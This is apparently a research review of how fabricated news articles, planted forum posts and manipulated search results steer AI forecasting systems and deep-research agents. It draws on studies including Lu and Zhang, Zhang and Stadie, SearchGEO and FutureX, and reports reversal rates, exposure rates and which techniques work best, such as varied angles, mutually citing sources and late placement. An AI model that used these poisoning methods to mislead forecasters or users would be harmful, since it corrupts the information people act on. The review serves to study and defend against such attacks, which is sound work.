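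The high ratings are also correct in a sense, because the filter judges only relevance. A more capable model in the same role would probably give similar ratings. Zhang and Stadie tested a system that runs on much newer models, grades each passage, and drops those it considers incorrect. It still reversed 84% of opposed forecasts when the fabricated article was among its passages.

### When stricter selection backfires

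The calibrated Qwen system reads fewer articles than the standard system and requires each to be more relevant. It forecasts better with genuine news alone, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.250. But five fabricated articles shifted its forecasts by 0.221 more than the placebo did, compared with 0.179 for the standard system. Lu and Zhang attribute the larger shift to the stricter filter, which removes a greater share of the genuine articles than of the fabricated ones. They report that planted articles made up 74% of the documents the calibrated system kept (3.7 of 5), compared with 41% in the standard system (4.1 of 10).

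The real difference in shares may be smaller, because the standard system keeps at most ten documents and may often keep fewer. In a separate test that made one forecast per document and one with no documents, Lu and Zhang counted about seven forecasts per question, which implies about six documents. If 4.1 of those six were planted, the share was already 68%.

The two systems also have different instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the filter. Under the calibrated system's instructions, the model should move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. This rule is sensible for genuine news, but a fabricated report of a bankruptcy filing meets it better than most real articles do. Five fabricated articles about the same event also avoid triggering the warning against single-source reports.

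Adding the average shifts to the clean averages puts the two systems at nearly the same point after the attack. The standard system's forecasts rose from an average of 0.49 on clean news to about 0.70 when the articles argued for yes, and the calibrated system's rose from 0.39 to about 0.68. The calibrated system moved further mainly because it started lower. Its more cautious design gave almost no protection against the attack, but it doesn't appear to have made the final forecasts worse.

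### How well the results carry over to other systems

The forecasters in this study were weak even without an attack. With genuine news, the standard Qwen system's Brier score was 0.250, the same as always answering 50% and worse than the 0.159 it scored without news. Market prices scored 0.074. Reading news helped the system rank likely events above unlikely ones, but it also raised the average forecast from 0.33 to 0.49, although only 15% of the questions resolved yes. The increase grew with the number of documents. A system that raises its forecast after reading almost any article on the topic is unusually easy to push toward yes. Forecasts that start just below 50% also need only a small push to count as reversals, so the reversal rates may exaggerate the attack's effect more than the average shifts do.

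This bias can't explain the whole result, because fabricated articles also moved forecasts toward no, against the drift. Larger models can overreact to news as well. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 150 questions with and without genuine news snippets. The news generally improved forecasts on finance questions but often worsened them on entertainment and technology. In one case, a model correctly doubted that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then switched to yes after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. With only 25 questions per subject, the differences between subjects are uncertain, but overreaction is not limited to models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Zhang and Stadie's tests on 2026 models support this, with reversal rates of 74% to 82% once the model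 had the fabricated article.

The rate at which the search found the articles may generalize less well. In Zhang and Stadie's stock-market tests, a single search by meaning, the same basic method that Lu and Zhang used, found the planted article in only about 2% of runs. This is probably partly because Lu and Zhang's systems searched with the question itself and five further queries, and considered 20 results instead of five. Their fabricated articles also addressed the question very directly, while Zhang and Stadie's stock articles reported an event and left the model to infer its effect on the price. The 84% figure therefore applies to one combination of search system, question and article, not to AI forecasters in general.

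Five articles that argued for yes reversed 74% of the standard system's eligible forecasts on Polymarket questions and 58% on Metaculus questions. Lu and Zhang note that the Metaculus questions look further ahead and have more detailed resolution criteria, either of which might make a single news event less decisive. There were only 57 Metaculus questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

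Finally, Lu and Zhang inserted their articles directly into an in-memory copy of the archive instead of publishing them, which assumes that a crawler would have found every one. Common Crawl's news crawler finds articles through the feeds and sitemaps of news sites, according to *NEWS-CRAWL*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of its documentation. An article on a new website might therefore never enter the archive, while one on a site the crawler already follows could enter quickly, since Common Crawl releases new files every day. If the crawler collected one planted article in three, an attacker would have to publish about fifteen to get five into the archive, and writing the extra ten with a language model would cost very little.

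## One fabricated article against two leading forecasting systems

Lu and Zhang's forecasters performed poorly even on genuine news, so their results don't show whether a fabricated article would change a stronger system's forecasts. Zhang and Stadie tested this with five newer models and with copies of two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system. Both systems search more widely than the 2024 pipeline and average several forecasts. Averaging reduced the fabricated article's effect, but the wider search found the article in about 90% of runs.

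### The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at an AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents work separately on the same question. Each is a language model that writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query, repeating this until it gives a probability. On the Norvane question, one agent might research the airline's debts while another looks at its passenger numbers.

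A supervisor, also a language model, then reads the reasoning of all ten agents, looks for disagreements and runs its own searches to settle them. It produces a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high, the system uses the new forecast. Otherwise, the system keeps the average of the agents' forecasts.

Restricting the supervisor in this way makes sense because models that read several forecasts and write their own, without further searches, give too much weight to outliers, as Alur and colleagues found. On a set of ForecastBench questions, one such model had a Brier score of 0.1168 when given ten forecasts, worse than the 0.1140 of their plain average. The supervisor, with its own searches and the confidence rule, scored 0.1125.

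The last step moves the forecast away from 50%, to correct for the models' tendency to forecast too close to it. It raises the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), to the power √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33, which become 4.34, or a probability of 81%. This correction cannot move a forecast across 50%, so it cannot cause a reversal. But if a planted article has already pushed the average to 70% and the event does not happen, the correction raises the squared error from 0.49 to 0.66.

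The Grok system is much simpler and has no supervisor. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that xAI gave its Grok 4.20 model the question and its standard tools for searching the web, searching posts on X and running Python code. The model produced eight forecasts, and xAI averaged them.

Builders favor wide search because it improves accuracy. On 64 market questions that were still open when the AIA Forecaster answered them, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, a score worse than always answering 50% would get. In a survey of 39 makers of forecasting bots, summarized in *AI forecasting in 2026*, those who used more research sources tended to score better (a correlation of 0.42).

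Bradly Stadie was an equal first author of the AIA report, so the attack study partly tests his own design. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt both systems from their published descriptions and replaced the web with a frozen archive of news, split into 220-word passages. In the AIA copy, each agent could run six searches that returned five passages each, and the supervisor could run three more. In the Grok copy, each of the eight forecasts could draw on six searches. For comparison, they tested five simpler systems that make one forecast, usually from five passages.

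### Questions and planted articles

The study ran its attack on 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions. The stock questions asked for a stock's return over one or five days, or the difference between two stocks' returns. The market questions came from ForecastBench and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and covered sports, politics and economic releases. Most came from markets with at least $30,000 in trades, so they were not obscure.

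Zhang and Stadie tested five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The last three were used in every experiment. Before the tests, they asked each model, without search, about some 20 events from after the forecast date, and none had information about them. A different language model then wrote one news report for each question, about an invented event that favored a chosen side. On the market questions, this was usually the side that traders considered less likely. The articles were not allowed to state the outcome.

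In one example, the Grok copy forecast how Disney's share price would move in the five trading days after 26 June 2026. Using genuine news, it forecast a rise of 1.4%, with seven of its eight forecasts pointing up. Zhang and Stadie then added an article to the archive with a false report that the Federal Trade Commission had unexpectedly fined Disney $2.5 billion. The system found the article through its own searches and forecast a fall of 2.4%, with seven of the eight forecasts pointing down. In one of these forecasts, it listed the fine alongside other bad news, such as a European patent ruling, and judged that together they outweighed a record film opening.

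### What happened once a model had read the article

In the forced set-up, the fabricated article was the first of five passages given to the model. It reversed 82% of opposed stock forecasts, averaged over the simpler systems and the three main models, and 74% of opposed market forecasts. The rate varied by at most 4 percentage points across the four periods of the stock questions, and by 8 points across the five periods of the market questions.

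Some forecasts change sides even when the system never sees a planted article, and this happened much more often on stock questions than on market questions. When the researchers ran a simple system twice on the same stock questions with no planted article, 17% of the forecasts that could have counted as reversals changed sides. On market questions, forecasts changed sides in 5% of the runs whose search had missed the article. Subtracting these rates from the two headline figures leaves about 65 percentage points on stocks and 69 on market questions, so the attack was at least as effective on market questions, despite their lower headline figure.

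Stock forecasts change sign easily because many are close to zero. A change from +0.2% to −0.8% counts as a reversal, although few people would have acted on the original forecast. Zhang and Stadie therefore looked separately at 83 questions on which the clean forecast opposed the article and was large enough to act on. One article reversed the forecast on 76% of these, so the result doesn't depend on forecasts that were nearly neutral.

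On market questions, the article reversed 88% of opposed forecasts in politics, 83% on economic releases and 51% in sports. One likely reason for the lower rate in sports is that a single event rarely decides the result. A false report of an injury makes the favorite less likely to win but may still leave it the favorite, whereas a false report that a government has withdrawn a bill nearly settles whether the bill will pass.

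Adding any new document could account for some of the change. To check this, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article, which the system had not retrieved, in the same position. The genuine article has no intended direction, so they counted how often each article changed the decision a user would take from the forecast (up, down or no action on stocks, and yes or no on market questions). The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of market decisions, while the fabricated one changed 64% and 52%. On stocks, the fabricated article moved the forecast by a median of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the genuine one.

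This control shows that the content of the fabricated article mattered, but not that false news moves models more easily than true news. The genuine articles were ordinary reports not chosen for their relevance to the question, while each fabricated article described a major event directly relevant to it. A true report of a $2.5 billion fine might have moved the Disney forecast just as far, and that change would have been justified. The models' mistake was accepting the event as real. They were also unreliable when asked directly whether a passage was fabricated.

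### How often each system found the article

In the second set-up, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search for itself. Four of the five simpler systems found it in only 2% to 4% of runs on stock questions. The fifth, which searched by both keyword and meaning, found it in 15%, because keyword matching favors an article about the exact company in the question. The fifth system's search is the single search discussed in the opening section. The exposure formula gave it an overall reversal rate of 28%, of which the attack contributed about 8 points.

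The table compares this single search with the two larger systems. The Grok copy ran on Grok 4.20, and the AIA copy ran on the three main models. The stock results with the systems' own searches come from 60 questions.

| Questions | System | Reversal, article forced in | Exposure, own search | Reversal, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Single search | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| Stocks | AIA copy | 54% | 88% | 33% |
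| Stocks | Grok copy | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | Single search | 51% | 23% | 16% |
| Sports | AIA copy | 31% | 88% | 22% |
| Sports | Grok copy | 33% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | Single search | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Politics | AIA copy | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Politics | Grok copy | 77% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | Single search | 83% | 28% | 30% |
| Economic releases | AIA copy | 62% | 89% | 46% |
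| Economic releases | Grok copy | 69% | 83% | 57% |

Searching more widely raises exposure because each query is another chance to find the article. If each search had a 17% chance of returning it and the searches were independent, twelve searches would find it at least once in 1 − 0.83¹² = 89% of runs. The AIA copy could make up to 60 searches. These aren't independent, since agents often look for the same things, but they approach the question in different ways.

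A further test suggests that variety matters more than the number of planted articles. When Zhang and Stadie put eight versions of the same article in the archive instead of one, exposure in the single search rose only from 21% to 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. Four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%, while four that shared an angle left it at 25%. Using ten agents with different queries has a similar effect, because one of them is likely to search for something the article covers.

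Genuine coverage can keep a planted article out of search results. On questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, searches found the article in only 5% of runs, because the archive held many real price reports that ranked higher. When the article was forced into the results, it reversed 88% of opposed forecasts, so the models were not more skeptical on these questions.

### The same reversal rate for different reasons

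On stock questions, the single-search system and the AIA copy each reversed 33% of the forecasts that the article opposed when they ran their own searches. Most of the single-search system's reversals would have happened without the attack, since it found the article in only one run in six. By the formula, the attack added about 9 percentage points. The AIA copy usually found the article, and averaging makes its forecasts more stable. A simpler system that reported the median of eight forecasts reversed only 9% with no attack. If the AIA copy is about as stable, the attack added roughly 24 points. Each AIA forecast cost about 26 cents in model fees, compared with 0.3 cents for a single-search forecast.

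The formula predicts reversal rates well for the single search on market questions. Using the 5% background rate, it predicts 15% in sports (16% measured), 32% in politics (31% measured) and 27% on economic releases (30% measured). It also works for the larger systems in politics, where it predicts 62% for the AIA copy and 75% for the Grok copy.

On stocks, however, it predicts about 85% for the Grok copy and about 50% for the AIA copy, while the measured reversal rates were 41% and 33%. The main reason is probably how the study counts exposure. In the forced set-up, every agent sees the article at the top of its first search results. In the free set-up, a run counts as exposed if at least one of the ten agents, or one of the eight forecasts, finds the article. An exposure of 90% therefore means that the article was found at least once in 90% of runs, not that 90% of the agents read it, so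 it overstates how much the forecasts depend on the article.

### What averaging dilutes

Suppose that the ten agents would give Norvane a 30% chance of bankruptcy based on genuine news, and that reading a false report raises an agent's forecast to 80%. If two agents find the report, the average forecast is 40%. If five find it, the average is 55%, so the system now forecasts bankruptcy as more likely than not. If all ten find it, the average is 80%, the same as the forecast of a single agent that read the report. Averaging reduces the article's effect only in proportion to the share of agents that missed it.

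The usual case for averaging is that different forecasters make different mistakes, which cancel out. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the standard formula for this. If *k* forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

Averaging ten forecasts with unrelated errors cuts the variance to a tenth of a single forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 82%, and adding more forecasts cannot bring it below 80%. A false article that most agents read gives them a shared error. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes averaging as canceling errors while preserving shared signal, but averaging also preserves the effect of a widely read fabrication. The agents' agreement can then look like strong evidence, although it comes from one source.

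In the AIA copy, averaging ten agents reduced the share of changed decisions by only 5 percentage points once every agent had seen the article. On stock questions with the article forced in, the attack changed 60% of a single search's decisions, 39% of an individual AIA agent's and 34% of the final system's. Most of the protection came from the agents' wider reading, since the fabricated article was one of about 22 passages for each agent but one of five for the single search.

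Using models from several companies might make their errors less alike, but older evidence suggests the gain would be small. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions, without search, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because their forecasts are all measured against the same yes-or-no outcomes, and when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong together. The planted articles provide more direct evidence. On the market questions, four models from four companies each reversed between 73% and 77% of the forecasts that the articles opposed.

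### Why the model can matter more than the design

Zhang and Stadie also ran both copied systems with different models inside. The results for stock questions, with the article forced in, were:

| System | Reversal with the three main models | Reversal with Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler systems | 80% | 97% |
| AIA copy | 54% | 96% |
| Grok copy | 60% | 93% |

Changing the model changed the result by 33 to 42 points in the two larger systems, while the systems differed from each other by only 3 to 5 points. A system's design determines how much other material an agent reads, but the weight the agent gives to one dramatic report among 22 passages depends on the model. The three main models gave the other passages some weight. Grok 4.20 followed the article almost every time, so the extra reading and averaging could do little to reduce the article's effect on its forecasts.

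Zhang and Stadie conclude from this that the model matters more than the system, but this holds only for stocks. On the market questions, Grok 4.20 reversed 74% of opposed forecasts in a single search, about the same as the other three models. The AIA design made a much larger difference there, with a reversal rate of 53% against 74% for the single search. It isn't clear why Grok 4.20's stock forecasts were so easily changed, and its figures rest on fewer questions than those of the other models. An operator could not safely assume from either result that changing the model or the design would protect a forecaster on a new kind of question.

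### A supervisor that noticed but rarely acted

A language model read the explanations that accompanied the attacked stock forecasts, and one of the authors spot-checked its work. The invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the single-search forecasts, 77% of the AIA agents' forecasts and 80% of the Grok copy's. Only 4% to 6% of the explanations raised any doubt that the event had happened.

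The AIA supervisor did better. In 29% of attacked runs, its reasoning included a warning that the event rested on a single news report or did not appear in other coverage. Such a warning could have exposed the false Tether bankruptcy in Lu and Zhang's experiment. But these warnings almost never affected the result, because the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs with the article forced in. In the other runs, the system reported the agents' average, which already included the article's effect.

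Giving the supervisor more power might not help. When the system searched for itself, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those, its own searches had returned the planted article, and it moved the forecast toward it. The supervisor is meant to check the agents' claims, but it searches the same archive, and it read the article in 78% of runs. A planted article can therefore reach the supervisor twice, through the agents' reasoning and through its own searches, and look like confirmation.

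Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, they gave language models misleading documents over several turns of a conversation about subjects such as health and finance. Models often acknowledged that the documents contradicted each other but still gave an unsafe recommendation. Among the four main models, the one that acknowledged contradictions most often also gave the most unsafe advice. The models were small and the automated ratings agreed poorly with human ones, so the exact rates mean little, but human ratings of a sample supported the general pattern.

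### Two false reports that contradict each other

An attacker may only want to make a forecast useless, not move it in a particular direction. The obvious method is to publish two fabricated articles that point in opposite directions, hoping to make the model too uncertain to give a clear answer. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 stock questions, inserting both articles into the material the model read.

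A forecast counted as cautious if it was too small to act on, such as a predicted move of less than 1.5% over five days for a single stock. On genuine news, 68% of the simpler systems' forecasts were this small. The share fell to 30% with one fabricated article and was 31% with two opposed articles. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large as on genuine news. Of the 614 explanations the systems wrote when given both articles, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction.

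The second article did take away the attacker's control over the forecast's direction. Forecasts followed the original article's side in 86% of cases when it appeared alone, 44% when the opposing article came second, and 35% when the opposing article came first, so order mattered less than what the articles reported. In one extreme case, though, order determined the direction. A system that had forecast a 0.6% rise for Texas Instruments read two invented stories, one about an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and one about a government antitrust suit. It forecast a 4.0% rise when the deal came first and a 6.5% fall when the suit came first.

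The AIA copy was a little more cautious, because its agents picked different sides and averaging partly canceled out their forecasts. With two opposed articles, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 54% for one article and 76% for genuine news.

The test may make the models look more confident than they were. The instructions required a single number and did not allow refusals, so a model could not report that the range of possible outcomes had widened. A large deal and a large lawsuit could both be real, and an analyst might reasonably decide that one matters more. Still, a model could have given a number near zero, as the same models usually did on genuine news. Someone who saw only the final number would not know that the evidence behind it conflicted.

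*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports a related effect with financial data. Twelve models could give a directional forecast on a nearly unpredictable price question, search for more information or decline. They gave a forecast in 24.5% of cases with no data panel, 37.6% with a genuine panel of market indicators and 36.8% with an invented one. Only some of the models behaved this way, and the panels barely changed the models' stated probabilities, whereas in Zhang and Stadie's tests the forecasts moved. In both studies, extra material made models commit more readily, whether or not the material was true.

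### How far the results apply to the real systems

The reversal rates may be somewhat high because Zhang and Stadie screened the articles. They kept a stock article only if it moved a separate test model in the intended direction. For four of the five market periods, they drafted 230 articles and approved 188 after checking, among other things, that each one pointed in the intended direction. An attacker's first draft would presumably work less often. But an attacker could run a similar check with any publicly available model, so the screening doesn't make the attack unrealistic.

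The exposure rates are harder to generalize because the archives were so small. Ten agents reading about 22 passages each could cover about 220 of the roughly 3,000 passages in a stock archive if they never overlapped, so they would be unlikely to miss an article about the right company.

However, Lu and Zhang's searches among millions of articles showed that a large archive is not necessarily much safer. The real AIA Forecaster's exposure also depends on what it is allowed to search. Alur and colleagues describe it searching high-quality news sources and an internal news collection, where an attacker may find it harder to plant an article than on the open web. The real Grok system, by contrast, draws on X, where anyone can post.

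Zhang and Stadie did not test the live systems, which might be less likely to find a fabricated article but better able to expose it. A real $2.5 billion fine would appear on the Federal Trade Commission's website and in hundreds of news reports, which a system with web access could look for. A frozen archive of two weeks' news offers few ways to make that check. But a system will look for confirmation only if it first treats the report as doubtful, and the individual agents and forecasts in these tests rarely did.

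## Forum posts and web pages that steer research agents

Zhang and Stadie's wide-searching forecasters usually found the fabricated article, but the archives they searched held only a few thousand passages. On the open web, an article on an unknown site may never appear in the search results. An attacker can avoid this problem by adding text to a page that AI systems already read, such as a Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article. Most of the evidence on this method comes from tests of deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. The agents were mainly asked for recommendations or facts, not probabilities.

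### Why different searches lead to the same pages

Search engines often return the same few popular pages for many different queries, so an outsider may be able to target a deep-research agent without predicting the wording of the queries it writes. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured this overlap with three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now old and weak. They answered 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software and investing in cryptocurrency.

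User-generated pages, which the public can add to, made up 17% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. More than half of the user-generated pages were on Reddit. The researchers chose topics that people often consult forums about, so the share is probably lower for most other questions. But they counted only eight large platforms, leaving out smaller forums and the comment sections of news sites.

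An attacker needs a page that comes up again and again. The recurrence of a page is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions in the group.

Suppose an agent researches four questions about Norvane: whether it will go bankrupt, miss a lease payment, cut routes or find a buyer. If a thread on an aviation forum turns up for three of the four, its recurrence is 0.75. A news story that turns up for only one has a recurrence of 0.25. Someone who adds a post to the thread can expect to reach three times as many of the agent's answers as someone who alters the news story.

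For each of the three agents, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared two vacuum cleaners. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 on canceling Comcast's internet service, 3 on cryptocurrency and 1 on weight-loss supplements. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, about a fifth of their combined list.

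A language model produced most of the questions by rewording each of a few originals ten times. The results therefore show that rewording a question rarely leads an agent to entirely new pages. They are weaker evidence about questions that differ in substance, like the four about Norvane.

### What a short addition to one page did

Zhang and colleagues used software to intercept the agent's search results, without posting anything online. If the results included a chosen page, the software added a short text promoting an invented product or business before the agent read them. Otherwise, the agent saw only genuine results.

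They tested two kinds of addition. In the snippet test, they added about 13 words to a search engine's short summary of one page. That summary is often all these agents see of a Reddit thread, because Reddit blocks them from opening it. In the full-thread test, they added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads, typically about 1,000 words long.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
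| Snippet: exposure | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Snippet: reports naming the product, once exposed | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Snippet: all reports naming the product | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Full thread: exposure | 36% | 76% | 62% |
| Full thread: reports naming the product, once exposed | 53% | 41% | 30% |
| Full thread: all reports naming the product | 19% | 31% | 18% |

In the full-thread test, the added text typically made up 0.5% to 4% of the words an agent retrieved, yet it had nearly as much effect as the snippet. None of the agents checks the reliability of each part of a page separately, so they give a stranger's post the same credibility as the whole thread.

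Reports named an invented product only when the agent had received the added text. The overall rate is therefore the rate at which agents received the text multiplied by the rate at which their reports then named the product. For Co-STORM's snippet test, that is 61% × 51% = 31%.

A mention can be much weaker than a recommendation. One report on cryptocurrencies discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum at length and then listed the invented "BananaCoin" among newer options. Cryptocurrency was one of the harder topics to manipulate. Once exposed to the planted content, Co-STORM named the invented currency in 30% of reports, OmniThink in 22% and STORM in none. For roadside assistance, the figures were 67%, 45% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious about an unknown currency than about an unknown roadside-assistance company, but the difference is uncertain because only 22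 questions were about cryptocurrency.

They later ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from real Reddit posts about supplements and other substances with little evidence behind them. They chose the subject after moderators of a biohacking forum complained that companies were already posting there to influence chatbots, as 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported. The agent received the added text for only 21.5% of the reports. The invented substance appeared in 46% of those, close to the rate in the main test, and in 10% of all reports. These questions vary more than those in the main test, so the main test probably overstates the reach of a single page.

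The researchers could only count citations for commercial agents, because they could not intercept the agents' searches and would not post false content online. User-generated pages made up 12% of the citations in reports by Gemini Deep Research, but 3 of 748 (0.4%) in reports by OpenAI Deep Research. These figures exclude pages that an agent read but did not cite.

### The cost of blocking user-generated pages

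An operator could block these pages. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM and ran the 176 questions again. The agent did not search further to replace the blocked pages. It retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had an average of 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. Another language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

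Blocking caused only very small measured losses in the reports, although the researchers describe it as harmful. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and could fail to reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking a fixed list of platforms also leaves agents exposed to every other site that accepts public posts. Statistical tests for unnatural wording did not work as a substitute, because the added text was more fluent than most genuine posts.

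The relevant effect on a forecaster is the change in its Brier score, which nobody has measured. The loss of accuracy is likely to be small for central bank decisions, since forum users seldom know more than the financial press. It might be larger for product launches or local events, where a user's post can be the earliest evidence.

### Endorsing a claim

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent endorses a manipulated claim, meaning that it presents the claim to the user as its own recommendation or conclusion. An agent that retrieves a manipulated page but ignores it, or cites it only for something harmless, has not endorsed the claim. For example, an agent endorses a false report about Norvane if it advises the user to expect a bankruptcy, but not if it mentions the report and calls it unconfirmed.

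The SearchGEO test has 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with genuine search results and six times with different kinds of manipulation, or 4,004 cases in total. Further experiments brought the number above 6,000. Each attack promoted an invented brand. During attacks, the agent's first search always returned the manipulated results, so the figures measure the effect of exposure but not its likelihood.

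The model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed the brand in none of its 264 attacked cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 2, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 83, or 31%. The average was 13%. The kind of manipulation mattered at least as much:

| Manipulation | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 0% | 2% |
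| Hidden text with false evidence | 2% | 0% | 18% |
| False search summary of a neutral page | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| One source with invented credentials | 14% | 0% | 27% |
| Three sources that seem independent | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37% | 2% | 66% |

The models almost never obeyed hidden commands, but many of them accepted false evidence.

Apparent agreement between sources was especially effective. When Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, its endorsement rate rose from 39% with one seemingly independent source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or moving the manipulated results up or down the list made little difference. In Lu and Zhang's forecasting experiment, higher-ranked planted articles were associated with larger shifts, but rank depended on the question, so differences between questions may explain part of that pattern.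 Chen and colleagues' result supports this explanation because they set the rank themselves.

### Why a resistant model may not stay resistant

The two most resistant models avoided the false brands in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually searched again and warned that the suspicious results might be coordinated. GPT-5.4-mini searched again in only 19% of cases, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mainly on what it had learned in training, which is no help with events after its knowledge cutoff.

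A smaller experiment shows that such protection can easily disappear. The researchers asked models which add-on, or "skill", to install in an AI agent. Skills are a new kind of product, and models know little about them. When three false sources recommended an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed it in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but even with no attack, it denied in 8 of 10 cases that a real agent program called OpenClaw, or its skills, existed. A forecaster that was this suspicious would resist fabricated reports but might also dismiss a true report of a surprising event.

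Endorsement is a yes-or-no measure, so it misses answers that move only part of the way toward the attacker's aim. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved, from 0 to 1. When three sources cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not endorse the brand still scored at least 0.3 higher than the answer to the same question with genuine results. The figure was about 2.6% for hidden text and false summaries, which rarely worked. That 2.6% probably reflects ordinary variation between runs. If so, the three-source attack accounts for about 12 of the 15 percentage points.

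These partial shifts were most common in finance, although finance had the lowest endorsement rates. Even a partial shift changes a forecaster's probability. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because GPT-5.4-mini wrote the manipulated pages, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. A different model agreed with its grades on a sample.

### Tests closer to forecasting

In July 2025, *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2025) tested four commercial deep-research agents with fake websites, using five questions about future events. The questions covered the next basketball and motor-racing champions, an esports tournament, the runner-up in New York's mayoral election and the end of a ceasefire. Each website promoted an unlikely answer, such as Jim Walden, the New York candidate with the lowest betting odds. The agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba gave the false answer to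 all five questions, despite also reading other sources. Google's Gemini agent never gave the false answer and refused to cite the fake websites.

This is the most direct test of deep-research agents on forecasting questions, but it has serious limits. The sites were too new to appear in search results, so the user's question included a link and described the page as breaking news. If a page did not sway an agent, the researchers revised it and tried again. They recorded a single answer to each question and no probability, so they would have missed even a large shift in an agent's forecast if it did not change the answer.

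Zeng and colleagues suggest that Gemini's resistance may have come from Google's search system, which can recognize a new or poor-quality website. A later study, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. Gemini Deep Research was given misleading documents as local files, which don't pass through a web search, and it adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The two studies may have used different versions of the agent, so the comparison is only suggestive. A check on the website would also not stop a false post on Reddit, because Reddit is an old and popular site.

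Zhu and colleagues' main experiment tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, on 100 research tasks. None of the reports reached the chosen false conclusion when there were no misleading documents, compared with 54.7% when there was one and 58.3% when there were five. Additional sources had a stronger effect in SearchGEO, perhaps because it takes more of them to get a model to recommend an unknown brand than to get it to accept a claim in what looks like a research paper.

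The style of a document also mattered. With three documents, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the documents looked like research papers, 44% when they looked like news articles and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test in which agents work out answers from business records, found a similar difference. GPT-5.4 gave a false answer on 84% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the answer came from a trade publication, and on 54% when it came from a cautious, anonymous forum post. Forum posts are therefore less persuasive than more formal documents, but they are useful to an attacker because they appear on pages that agents already read.

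Timing had an even larger effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The agents adopted the false conclusion in about 40% of reports when they received the document before starting their research and in 85.5% when they received it just before writing. Genuine evidence found later can apparently displace an early error, but agents that receive the document last find no further evidence to correct it. In the AIA copy that Zhang and Stadie tested, the supervisor makes the last searches, which may help explain why it usually followed the planted article when it overruled the agents.

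*DRNOISE* also helps explain why one false page can outweigh many true ones. No single record in the test gives the answer, so an agent has to combine several, such as safety certificates and delivery dates. When the researchers added one document that stated a false answer outright, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 found at least one relevant true record in every run, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. It could weigh the evidence, but the false answer led it to stop searching too soon.

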